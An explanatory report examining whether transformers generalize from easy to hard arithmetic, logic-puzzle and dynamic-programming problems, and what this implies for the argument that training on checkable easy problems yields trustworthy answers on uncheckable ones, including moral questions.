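# Compositional generalization failures of transformers on arithmetic and algorithmic tasks

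## What is the easy-to-hard argument, and what does it assume about mathematics?

Compositional generalization is the ability to solve new combinations of steps or skills after learning them separately or in other combinations. A child who knows the times tables and how to carry and add columns can multiply two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before. Language models have often failed at this. Some multiply single digits almost perfectly but get long multiplications wrong, and some solve problems of the length they saw in training but fail on longer ones. Models show the same pattern on logic puzzles and on dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by first solving smaller versions of it and storing the results. Researchers call these compositional tasks because the answer comes from combining the results of simpler steps.

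These failures matter outside arithmetic because of the hope that training a model on easy problems, where people can check its work, will also make it reliable on harder ones. People might then come to rely on its judgment for questions they cannot check. Mathematics looks like the best case for this hope, since hard mathematical problems seem to consist of easy ones put together.

### How language models produce and learn answers

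Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a group of digits. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits the computation between one token and the next.

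That limit is one reason to let a model write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next. A model that has written 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410 only has to add the two results to get 47 × 36 = 1,692.

A model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it by training it further on examples of a particular task, such as mathematics problems with worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model tries its own answers instead of copying worked solutions, and training makes the good answers more likely. This requires a way to tell which answers are good. In arithmetic, a program can compare the final number with the correct one. For other tasks, developers often train a second model, called an evaluator, to score the first model's answers.

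In-distribution problems are of the same kind and size as those in training, while out-of-distribution problems differ from them, for instance by having longer numbers or covering a new subject. A model can score almost perfectly on in-distribution problems and still fail badly on out-of-distribution ones. The easy-to-hard argument is about going from the first kind of problem to the second.

### The argument and the people who make its parts

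No single author makes the whole argument. Assembled from its parts, it goes like this:

1. People can reliably check answers to easy problems.
2. In mathematics, models that receive supervision only on easy problems also get better at hard ones.
3. They get better because hard mathematical problems consist of easy steps.
4. Questions that people cannot check, including contested moral questions, relate to easy questions in roughly the way that hard mathematics relates to easy mathematics.
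5. So similar training might yield trustworthy answers where people cannot check.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest statement of the mathematical part of the argument, premises 1 to 3. The researchers worry that the usual ways of training AI systems to behave as intended will fail on tasks beyond human ability, because they depend on human demonstrations or judgments. They propose confining human supervision to easy tasks. They tested this on competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5, treating levels 1 to 3 as easy and supplying their solutions, and treating levels 4 and 5 as hard and supplying only the questions. The setup resembles the situation of mathematicians, who have a large stock of solved problems and a few famous unsolved ones.

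Sun and colleagues assume premise 1, stating in a footnote that they take human supervision on easy tasks to be of high quality in general. They support premise 2 with experiments, and so does *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), which covers questions from third-grade science up to college level. For premise 3, they observe that people can often break a complex task into smaller steps and verify each one. They relate this to earlier work on compositional generalization, such as least-to-most prompting, in which the model reduces a problem to a series of easier sub-problems and solves those.

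The idea that hard problems consist of easy steps also shapes their scoring method. Their evaluator scores each line of a proposed solution, then uses either the product of those scores or the lowest one as the score for the whole solution, so only the quality of the individual steps counts. The idea motivated the design, but a higher score on level 5 problems shows only that something carried over from the easy problems, not what carried over.

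Others extend the argument from mathematics to questions without checkable answers. *GENIES* (2023) states the general aim of generalizing from examples that developers can reliably verify to examples they cannot. Its example is an evaluator that learns to judge grocery lists for healthy meals and must then judge attempts at major advances in AI safety research. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike (2024) applies the idea to fuzzy tasks that may have no single crisp answer, such as deciding which of two responses is less offensive or whether an AI agent's long series of actions harmed someone. In the boldest version Leike considers, a model learns human values from a small number of stated preferences and applies them everywhere. Leike admits to having been sceptical of this and wants the experiment run.

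One result in the same talk gives some reason for caution, although its set-up differs from easy-to-hard training. Leike and colleagues at OpenAI had small models label training data for much larger ones, as a stand-in for humans supervising systems more capable than themselves. The large models clearly outperformed the small ones on ordinary language tasks, but hardly did so at predicting which responses people prefer, the task closest to human values. The small models' labels were unreliable, whereas the easy-to-hard argument assumes reliable ones, and Leike notes that small models are an imperfect stand-in for people.

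*Can AI do philosophy?*, by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman that explicitly extends the argument to moral questions. Developers would train several highly capable AI systems that reason in different ways, with some giving more weight to intuition and others to simplicity, for example. They would then see which system does best on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, and trust that system on philosophical questions that nobody can check. Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of about 60% that AI systems could, in principle, find correct answers to major moral questions. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to such reflective AI systems once they have been well tested.

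Shulman's plan does not need premise 3, because it relies on good reasoning habits carrying over from one subject to another, whether or not the hard questions in either subject consist of easy steps. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the habits might not carry over. Success in checkable subjects may depend mostly on finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics may depend a great deal on starting from the right intuitions. Premise 4 could therefore be supported by a shared structure in the problems or by a shared skill in the reasoner, and the experiments on composition bear much more directly on shared structure.

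Ethics has something like a division into easy and hard cases. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) compares the verdicts of five leading models, with and without a chain of thought. Overall agreement was high, but mostly because of easy cases. The models split on cases that moral philosophers also dispute: variants of the footbridge problem (whether to push one person to their death to save several), torture to find a ticking bomb, harmless violations of taboos, and editing the genes of embryos. Letting the models reason first narrowed the disagreement on those cases, but produced new splits on roughly 5% of the cases they had agreed on. Agreement would not show that the verdicts were correct, since five models with similar training could share a mistake.

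Models can also be trained to apply a moral outlook to new cases. *MoralReason* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on 680 ambiguous scenarios, with reasoning written out for particular moral theories. On scenarios outside the training data, the models' alignment scores rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on overall welfare, and by 0.450 for deontology, which judges them by duties. The scores measure how closely a model follows a theory its trainers chose, so a model could score perfectly with the wrong theory. Applying a given theory is probably the part of moral thought most like mathematics.

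### The objection from moral reasons

The standard reason for doubting premise 4 is that ethics lacks the structure of mathematics. The best-known source of this objection is the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*. Dancy defends the holism of reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or count against it.

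Having promised to do something is ordinarily a reason to do it. On Dancy's view, though, if someone extracted the promise by threats, it is no reason at all, rather than a small reason that other considerations outweigh. The absence of threats is not itself a reason to keep the promise either. Dancy calls it an enabling condition, a background fact without which the promise would not have counted as a reason.

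In the simplest model of moral judgment, each feature of an act has a fixed weight, and the act is right if the sum w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ is positive. Someone who had learned the weights from easy cases, with one or two features each, could work out a case with ten. Holism denies that the weights are fixed. The weight of a promise depends on what else is true of the case, so a judge could be right about every easy case and still go wrong in a hard one containing a feature that changes the others' weights. Dancy was writing about human judgment. For AI, the worry is that a perfect record on easy moral cases would give no assurance about hard ones.

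Dancy accepts that a simpler case can show what a feature might be doing in a harder one, and that a judge can learn from experience what to look for. The mistake, in Dancy's words, is to think "it mattered there and so it must matter here". On this view, a model could learn a good deal from easy moral cases, but that gives us little reason to trust its answers to the hard cases without checking them.

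Philosophers who believe in moral principles can reply that reasons can depend on context and still follow rules, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) points out. There may be a finite number of features that can serve as reasons, and a finite number of conditions that switch them on and off in regular ways. The rule for promises would then be longer than "keep them", but a learner could still acquire it. To block this reply, the objector must make the stronger claim that no finite rule can derive the verdict from all the reasons in a case and whether each counts for or against. The philosopher Selim Berker argues that defenders of Dancy's position are committed to that claim, and that together with holism it leaves them unable to say what "counting in favour" means.

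The dispute matters for machines because a trained network is a finite list of numbers, so whatever it computes has a finite rule. If no finite rule gives the right moral verdicts, no network could get every case right, though it might get very many right. If a complicated finite rule does, a network could learn it from easy cases only if those cases contain enough information.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, draws a similar contrast without relying on holism. Carlsmith treats much of philosophy as out-of-distribution generalization, in which people extend a concept such as honesty from familiar cases to strange ones. One might expect all rational beings to converge on similar methods in science and mathematics, but in ethics there may be no uniquely correct way to extend a concept, and no experiment shows that an extension was wrong. Teaching ethics to an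 AI may therefore be more like raising someone in a culture than like teaching mathematics.

Dancy's holism and Carlsmith's doubts both challenge premise 4, the comparison between ethics and mathematics, but not premise 3. The objection from holism grants that mathematics is compositional and argues that ethics is different. Seven times six is 42 in a short multiplication and in a long one, and a valid step in a proof stays valid whatever lines come after it. A critic can raise this objection without looking at how a model actually solves a hard problem, so the mathematical half of the argument can go unexamined.

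### Three meanings of "mathematics is compositional"

The phrase can mean at least three things, and the easy-to-hard argument tends to slide between them.

- **Claim A**, about problems: hard mathematical problems decompose into simpler steps.
- **Claim B**, about the model's internal process: when a model solves such a problem, the computation inside it follows a decomposition of this kind.
- **Claim C**, about the model's success: a model that can do the steps, or some combinations of them, also succeeds on new combinations.

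Claim A is plainly true of long multiplication, but it becomes trivial if any division into steps counts, because almost any procedure can be divided into steps if they are small enough. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), a survey, repeats a warning from linguistics that compositionality means very little until someone specifies the parts and the rules for combining them. The easy-to-hard argument needs steps that also occur in easy problems and that people can check there. A finished proof usually meets the second condition, since a reader can go through it line by line. It is much less clear whether the search for the proof breaks into steps in the same way.

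Claim B can be false where claim A is true. A model might reach 1,692 for 47 × 36 by computing the two partial products and adding them. It might also estimate that the answer is near 1,700, work out separately that it must end in 2, and fill in the rest from similar problems in its training data. Both methods give the same answer, so distinguishing them requires evidence about the network's internals or its pattern of mistakes. The survey shows that researchers have disagreed widely on the general question. Greff and colleagues argued in 2020 that neural networks fall short of human compositional generalization because they cannot bind separate pieces of information, while Pavlick argued in 2023 that language models can already encode and process symbols.

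Researchers have mostly tested claim C, because testing it requires only a careful choice of training and test problems. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes a well-known example by Lake and Baroni from 2018. Their network learned to turn commands such as "walk left" into sequences of actions. The training data included the verb "jump" only on its own. They then tested whether the network could follow commands that combined "jump" with other words, which a learner that had grasped the rules would do without trouble.

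None of the three claims guarantees another. A model can succeed on new combinations using a method nothing like the textbook one, which would make C true and B false. Or it can follow the textbook steps but get one in fifty wrong, so that it fails most long problems even though its procedure is right. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) criticizes earlier studies for using tasks that require composition without connecting them to a clear notion of compositionality, and it distinguishes five ways a network's behaviour can be compositional.

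Premise 3 explains why training on easy problems helps with hard ones, and it depends on B and C. But people usually support it with A, the observation that the problems themselves can be broken into steps. The experiments below test B and C. Some give models problems larger than any in their training, or problems that require two skills the models learned separately. Others examine the models' errors and internal computations for signs of the textbook procedure.

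## How did language models do on multiplication, logic puzzles and dynamic programming?

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of these failures, tested language models on three tasks that a short computer program solves perfectly: multiplying long numbers, solving logic grid puzzles, and solving a small dynamic-programming problem. The researchers hypothesized that transformers handle such tasks by matching them to pieces of calculations from their training, without learning the underlying rules. They also hypothesized that early mistakes spread through a long calculation and make large problems almost impossible to solve correctly.

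The study's scores are now out of date, but it still deserves a close look because its conclusion about how the models worked goes beyond those scores, and newer scores do not settle whether it is right.

### Drawing a calculation as a graph

A computation graph is a diagram of the values an algorithm computes to reach an answer. Each node holds one value, and arrows show which earlier values were used to compute it. For multiplication, Dziri and colleagues used the schoolbook method with five basic operations: multiplying two digits, adding, taking the last digit of a number, taking the carry, and joining digits.

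For 7 × 49, the inputs are the digits 7, 4 and 9. The method then produces eight more values:

| Operation | Result | Longest path from an input | Shortest path from an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 9 | 63 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 × 4 | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| Last digit of 63 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Carry from 63 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 28 + 6 | 34 | 3 | 2 |
| Last digit of 34 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Carry from 34 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Join 3, 4 and 3 | 343 | 5 | 3 |

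Reasoning depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before it. Here it is 5, because 343 depends on 34, which depends on the carry from 63.

Reasoning width is meant to measure how many values a solver must keep track of at once. To find it, the researchers take each node's shortest distance from an input and look for the most common distance. In this graph the distances 0, 2 and 3 tie, with three nodes at each, so the width can reasonably be taken as three. A simpler measure, average parallelism, divides the number of nodes by the depth, which gives 11 / 5 = 2.2.

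Longer numbers make the graph deeper and wider. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products instead of two, and the solver must then add three rows. The graph can also be turned into a scratchpad by writing out its nodes in words, placing each value after the ones it depends on.

### The logic puzzles and the list problem

The logic puzzles describe a row of houses and give clues about who lives where. In one example with three houses, the residents are Peter, Eric and Arnold, and each has a favourite sport and a car. Arnold lives in the third house, Eric loves basketball, and the tennis fan lives next to the soccer fan. Placing Eric requires combining these clues. Since the tennis and soccer fans are neighbours, the basketball fan must live at one end of the row. Arnold has the third house, so Eric lives in the first, which then helps to place the cars. The nodes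 of the graph are partly filled grids, and the program that draws the graph always fills in whichever cell needs the fewest clues.

The third task is to choose numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible, without choosing two neighbours. Taking the largest number first does not always work. In [4, 5, 4], it gives 5, while choosing the two fours gives 8. Dynamic programming finds the largest sum by working out the best total for the end of the list first, and then for longer and longer stretches.

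Write aᵢ for the number in position i, and dpᵢ for the best total from position i to the end. Skipping aᵢ leaves a best total of dpᵢ₊₁. Taking it rules out the next number, so the best total is aᵢ + dpᵢ₊₂. A solver can also choose nothing, for a total of 0. So:

dpᵢ = max(dpᵢ₊₁, aᵢ + dpᵢ₊₂, 0)

For the list [3, 2, 5, −1, 4], the calculation runs from right to left:

- dp₅ = max(4, 0) = 4
- dp₄ = max(4, −1, 0) = 4
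- dp₃ = max(dp₄, 5 + dp₅, 0) = max(4, 9, 0) = 9
- dp₂ = max(dp₃, 2 + dp₄, 0) = max(9, 6, 0) = 9
- dp₁ = max(dp₂, 3 + dp₃, 0) = max(9, 12, 0) = 12

The best total is 12. A second pass, from left to right, finds which numbers add up to it. The solver takes 3, because 3 + dp₃ equals dp₁, and must then skip 2. It takes 5, because 5 + dp₅ equals dp₃, then skips −1 and takes 4. The models had to output these choices rather than the total, writing 1 for each chosen number and 2 for each of the others, so the correct output is [1, 2, 1, 2, 1].

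### Scores in 2023

Between January and May 2023, Dziri and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the smaller models FlanT5 and LLaMA. Without examples in the prompt, ChatGPT correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%. With two four-digit numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 4%, according to Dziri's summary, *Faith and fate* (2023). Accuracy on the logic puzzles and dynamic programming problems also dropped towards zero as the problems grew. Adding a few worked solutions to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy on three-digit numbers to 92%, but hardly helped on the largest problems.

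To test whether the models just needed more practice, the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with answers, 142,000 dynamic-programming questions and 41,000 puzzles. (An appendix swaps the last two figures, but 142,000 matches the dynamic-programming task, which has 177,155 possible lists of up to five whole numbers between −5 and 5, 80% of them used for training.) The multiplications went up to three digits by three and four digits by two, and the puzzles up to four houses with four attributes.

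GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones. This happened with longer numbers in multiplication, bigger logic puzzles, and, in the dynamic programming task, lists of six to ten numbers after training on lists of up to five.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on scratchpads, with every step of the working written out. For multiplication, they trained it on problems of up to three digits by two. GPT-3 again did almost perfectly on the sizes it had seen and failed completely on problems with deeper or wider graphs.

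This is close to a direct test of the easy-to-hard argument. GPT-3 was trained on many easy problems with correct answers and working, and it learned to solve them almost perfectly, but it still could not solve slightly harder ones. The result is evidence against premise 2 for this model and these tasks, although Sun and colleagues found gains on hard competition problems after training on easy ones.

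Dziri and colleagues also tested whether longer training would help, because small networks sometimes start to generalize long after they have fitted their training data, a phenomenon called grokking. They kept training GPT-3 on multiplication well past the point where its accuracy on familiar sizes had levelled off, for 60 passes through the data without scratchpads and 40 with them. The two runs cost $50,000 and $40,000 respectively, and neither improved accuracy on larger problems.

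The other possible cause was GPT-3's tokenization, which can group several digits into one token. The researchers trained GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model, from scratch on 90 million multiplications of numbers with up to four digits, using one token per digit. It failed even on three-digit by three-digit problems, which its training covered. Giving each digit its own token was therefore not enough, at least for a model that had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

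### The evidence for pattern matching

Dziri and colleagues argue that models fail on large problems because they learned the wrong method, not because they learned the right one badly. In their view, the models matched pieces of a new problem to pieces of old ones. Their evidence comes from three analyses.

The first looks for shortcuts, using a quantity called relative information gain:

RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

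H(Y) is the uncertainty about some part Y of the answer, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows part X of the question. The score is 1 if X completely determines Y and 0 if X is no help at all. The last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their product, so that score is 1. Their first digits largely determine the first digit of the product, with a score of about 0.79. But the last digits alone reveal little about the second-to-last digit of the product, with a score of about 0.1.

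A model could therefore get the first and last digits of an answer right without doing the whole calculation, and the models often got those digits right when the full answer was wrong. The list problem has shortcuts too. For lists of five or more numbers, the first three numbers almost determine whether to take the first one, with a score of 0.97, and the models did best on that part of the answer.

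For the second analysis, the researchers counted how often each sub-calculation, meaning a value and everything that led up to it, appeared in the training data. In both multiplication and dynamic programming, the sub-calculations behind correct answers appeared significantly more often than those behind wrong answers.

The third analysis sorts the mistakes in the models' written working. Dziri and colleagues call a value fully correct if it and everything before it are right. Otherwise they distinguish three kinds of error:

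- A **local error** is a wrong calculation from correct values, such as 7 × 9 = 56.
- A **propagation error** is a correct calculation from a wrong value, such as carrying 5 from that 56.
- A **restoration error** is a correct value that comes from a wrong calculation. If a model has carried 5 by mistake and then writes 28 + 5 = 34, it has the right number for the wrong reason.

Almost every value in the early layers of the graph was fully correct, but the share fell steeply towards zero in later layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. Restoration errors were common in the puzzles and the lists. Multiplication had hardly any in some settings, but the researchers found something similar in four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from the scratchpad training. There, 82.3% of the correct answers followed working that contained at least one error.

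Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized single steps but could not combine them. They suggest that the models recalled the correct answers that followed wrong intermediate steps, since a question and its answer probably appear together in training text more often than the steps between them.

### Does it follow that the models had no procedure?

Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that all of this evidence is indirect. They could not look inside OpenAI's models, so they could not check which earlier text a model relied on when it wrote a number. They add that writing out the steps differently might give different results, and that their budget kept them from training longer on more data.

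The second analysis, on familiar sub-calculations, uses a flawed measure. The researchers searched the training scratchpads for the steps the model had written. Those scratchpads contain only correct steps, so a wrong step could never match, and wrong answers were bound to look less familiar. Even without this flaw, a link between familiarity and accuracy would be weak evidence that the model doesn't follow a procedure, because people who know long multiplication also make fewer mistakes on the products they have practised most.

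The large number of propagation errors is consistent with a model that has learned the procedure. Suppose a model calculating 7 × 49 makes one slip and writes 7 × 9 = 56. It takes 6 as the last digit, carries 5, adds 28 + 5 = 33, splits that into 3 and 3, and answers 336. The study's definitions count this as one local error followed by six propagation errors, even though every step after the slip follows the textbook method. One would also expect accuracy to decline as problems get larger if a model used a sound procedure but occasionally slipped. Dziri and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that such slips make failure almost certain on long enough problems.

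A constant error rate per step cannot explain all of the failures. A model that is almost perfect at multiplying three-digit by two-digit numbers must make very few mistakes per step, so one more digit should lower its accuracy only slightly. But the fine-tuned GPT-3's accuracy fell almost to zero. This drop just beyond the training sizes is the study's best evidence that GPT-3 had not learned the general rule. The drop does not show what GPT-3 had learned instead, and a model could also fail there because it loses track of positions in a text longer than it is used to.

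The 82.3% figure is good evidence about the written working, because a correct answer that comes after a mistake did not simply follow from the working. But the percentage covers only correct answers, and GPT-3 probably gave few of those on a problem size it had not been trained on. The researchers also counted any value missing from their reference graph as wrong, so they would have marked an unusual but valid method as faulty. Nor must the correct answers have come from memory if they did not come from the working. The network may have computed some of them internally while writing something else, since there are 810,000 products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, too many for most of them to have appeared often in its training data.

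The shortcuts are the most ambiguous evidence. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) tested seven sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on products of numbers up to 99, which the models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. In the smallest model, 58% of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten, up to 100. In the largest, 90% were. An answer that is off by a multiple of ten has the right last digit, which Dziri and colleagues had taken as a sign of a shortcut. Sato takes these errors as a sign that the larger models use something like long multiplication and make mistakes when carrying. Both readings fit, because the shortcut for the last digit is also the first step of long multiplication.

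Sato also compared accuracy with how often each multiplication appears in a large collection of web text. The correlation fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest, which suggests that the largest model relied less on memory. Part of that drop is probably an artefact, because the largest model was right 98.6% of the time, leaving few errors to correlate with frequency.

Other mistakes do not look like ordinary carrying errors. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications, again without working or tools. Accuracy generally fell as the number of carries rose, as it would for a person. But when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its digit differed from the correct one by an even number 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. A carry that is off by one would make the difference odd. The pattern was much weaker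 in two related models and absent in those from Meta and Google, so different models may well multiply in different ways.

Dziri and colleagues were right to suspect that the layout of the steps matters. Their multiplication scratchpad spells out every single-digit product and carry, but then adds the rows in one line without showing the carries. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports the same weakness. A very small transformer got the single-digit products and the zeros right and could add two numbers almost perfectly, but it scored 0% on long multiplication, mainly because the format made it sum as many as nine numbers in a single step. The final score alone doesn't show that the model could do the other parts of the task.

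*PENCIL* (2025) tests one small architecture on logic puzzles with two ways of writing out the working. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model solved 25% of puzzles with five houses and five attributes, close to guessing. When it could delete intermediate steps it no longer needed, it solved 97%. The training and test puzzles were the same size, so this does not show that the model could handle larger ones. But it does show that failure with one kind of scratchpad is weak evidence about what transformers can learn. Changes to training can matter as much. In the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication*, a two-layer model failed completely under standard training and reached 99% after a single addition to the training procedure.

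Dziri and colleagues have a strong case against claim C for GPT-3, because the model did not extend its skills to larger problems under any training they tried. They have a much weaker case against claim B, that the model's internal process follows the steps of the problem.

### Multiplication since then

Scores have risen a great deal. By late 2024, according to AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), GPT-4o still had trouble with four-digit numbers, but OpenAI's o1 had trouble mainly beyond nine digits. o1 was an early reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

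The highest recent scores come from an informal check, *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025). Each model tries seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right.

The page omits whether the models could use tools and how much reasoning they did, and the test has only seven problems. The answer to the hardest one may well appear in training text because its digits follow a tidy pattern. No model had solved that problem in May 2025, but the comparison with that earlier run is unreliable. The earlier run checked answers against a rounded value, so it may have marked a correct answer wrong, and sanand0 did not rerun the older models.

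*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) is a more systematic benchmark that tests models on 10,000 multiplications without tools. It measures the difficulty of a problem by its load, which is the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits. The load of 47 × 36 is 4 × 4 = 16, and multiplying two four-digit numbers without zeros has a load of 8 × 8 = 64. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts accuracy from load.

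GPT-5.4's accuracy curve crosses 50% at a load of about 69, and GPT-4o's at about 53. For numbers without zeros, GPT-5.4's curve implies more than 99% accuracy on three-digit by three-digit multiplication, about 68% on four by four, and less than 1% on five by five. GPT-4 did far worse in 2023, with 59% on three by three and 4% on four by four, but both models were near-perfect on small problems and their accuracy fell steeply soon after.

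Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the other models. It made no mistakes up to a load of 100 and began making them only at around 360, roughly the load of multiplying two ten-digit numbers. It also wrote at least ten times as much text and took over an hour, compared with minutes for the others.

That difference in the amount of writing seems to matter most. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports scores for the same models with as much reasoning as possible and with little or none. It counts an answer as correct if the first 15 significant digits are right.

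| Model | Multiplication, maximal reasoning | Multiplication, minimal or no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.2% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 63.6% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.2% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 13.6% |

All five models do about equally badly without much reasoning, with GPT-5 nearly the worst, but their scores vary widely when they reason more. GPT-5.4's low scores on five-digit numbers would make sense if it did little reasoning in that benchmark.

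Sato also tested GPT-5.2 with instructions to reply with only the number. It got every product of numbers up to 126 right and made its first mistake on 127 × 82, answering 10,314 instead of 10,414. So GPT-5.2 still has the limit that Dziri and colleagues found for answers without working, but it appears at larger numbers.

Whether these gains support the easy-to-hard argument depends on what the models were trained on. Dziri and colleagues knew exactly which problems GPT-3 had been fine-tuned on, so they could tell which ones were new to it. Developers do not publish that information for the newer models, which may have been trained to multiply ten-digit numbers. The newer models' scores show that transformers can carry out long multiplications if they write out enough of the working, but not that training on short multiplications was sufficient.

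### Logic puzzles and dynamic programming since then

Larger logic puzzles have become solvable too, though results depend heavily on test conditions. ZebraLogic, a common benchmark, has 1,000 puzzles, ranging from two houses with two attributes to six houses with six attributes. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved 62.5% of the three-by-three puzzles and 10% of the four-by-four ones with a chain of thought. GPT-4o solved 90% and 72.5% of puzzles of the same sizes by writing a program to find the solution.

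*From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best official score without tools on the whole benchmark is 91.7%, by OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its high setting. But *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) reports only about 42% for o3-mini on four-by-five puzzles with five irrelevant clues added. The two tests differ in several ways, so the extra clues may not explain the whole gap.

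Skaisgiris and colleagues also tested small open models, and accuracy again fell as the puzzles grew. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) solved 98% of the puzzles with fewer than 1,000 possible arrangements, 71% of those with up to a million, 6.5% of those with up to 10 billion, and none of the larger ones. The researchers capped each answer at 4,096 tokens. A version of the same model trained to reason at length did far worse, solving 79% of the smallest puzzles and 8% of the next size up, probably because it reached the cap before finishing. Accuracy can therefore collapse because of a length limit even though the result looks like a failure to reason.

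They then had the first model translate each clue into a formal constraint, and a conventional program searched for an arrangement that satisfied all of them. If the program found no solution or several, the model could correct its translation. This raised the model's score on the largest group of puzzles from zero to 51.5%. The best model in the study reached 97.9% overall with the same method. The small model, at least, was much better at interpreting single clues than at combining them, and Dziri and colleagues described the models of 2023 in the same way.

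The list problem has had much less attention, and there seem to be no published scores on it for newer models, with or without tools.

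## What do transformers learn in place of the textbook procedure?

Dziri and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 matched new problems to pieces of old ones, but they could not look inside it to check. Other researchers have since studied models they could inspect, including small transformers they trained only on arithmetic. Some of these models learn a procedure, although not the one that schools teach. Whether a model learns one can depend on small details of the data, such as a space between digits.

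### Why the middle digits of a product are hard

Long multiplication also works column by column, without a separate row for each digit. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, describe this version with a few formulas. Number the digits of a and b from the right, starting at zero, so that a₀ is the units digit of a. For column k of the answer:

- The column sum is sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ, over all pairs of digits with i + j = k.
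- The running sum is tₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁, where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column to the right (and r₋₁ = 0).
- The digit is cₖ = tₖ mod 10, which is the last digit of the running sum.
- The carry is rₖ = ⌊tₖ / 10⌋, which is the running sum without its last digit.

In 12 × 34, a₁ = 1, a₀ = 2, b₁ = 3 and b₀ = 4:

| Column | Products | Column sum | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
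| Units | 2 × 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 2 × 3 and 1 × 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The answer is 408.

When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the units digit of the answer depends only on the product of their units digits. The fourth digit from the right depends on ten such products, four in its own column and six in the columns to its right, whose carries can reach it. The digits further left depend on even more products, but the leading digits of the two numbers give a good estimate of how the answer begins. The middle digits can't be estimated this way. A model that writes the answer from right to left also can't work out the carry from the digits it has already written, because running sums of 10 and 20 both leave a 0 but carry 1 and 2.

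In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately a one-layer transformer predicted each digit of the product of two five-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. It got the units digit right every time and the first digit right 91% of the time. Its accuracy on the six middle digits was between 9.5% and 13.4%, about what guessing would give.

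They also tried multipliers with zeros in the middle, such as 30007. The schoolbook method then produces only two non-zero rows, which overlap in two columns. Accuracy fell to 29% and 40% there and stayed above 85% in all the other columns. So the model could multiply by a single digit fairly well but could not reliably add the rows where they overlap.

### A model that learned to multiply

Bai and colleagues compared a transformer that fails at multiplication with one that succeeds. Both had two layers and trained on the same 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, with the digits written from right to left. The failing model, trained only on questions and answers, never got more than about 1% of the products right, even after 60 passes through the data, and a 12-layer model did no better.

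The second model learned by a method called implicit chain of thought. At the start of training, each example included written working. For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360 (408), where 48 is 12 × 4, 360 is 12 × 30, and the number in brackets is the total so far. With each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the beginning of the working, until only the question and the answer remained. The model therefore had to do internally the steps it could no longer write. After 13 passes, it got all 1,000 test problems right. The training examples covered only about one in a thousand of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so the model can't have memorized the answers.

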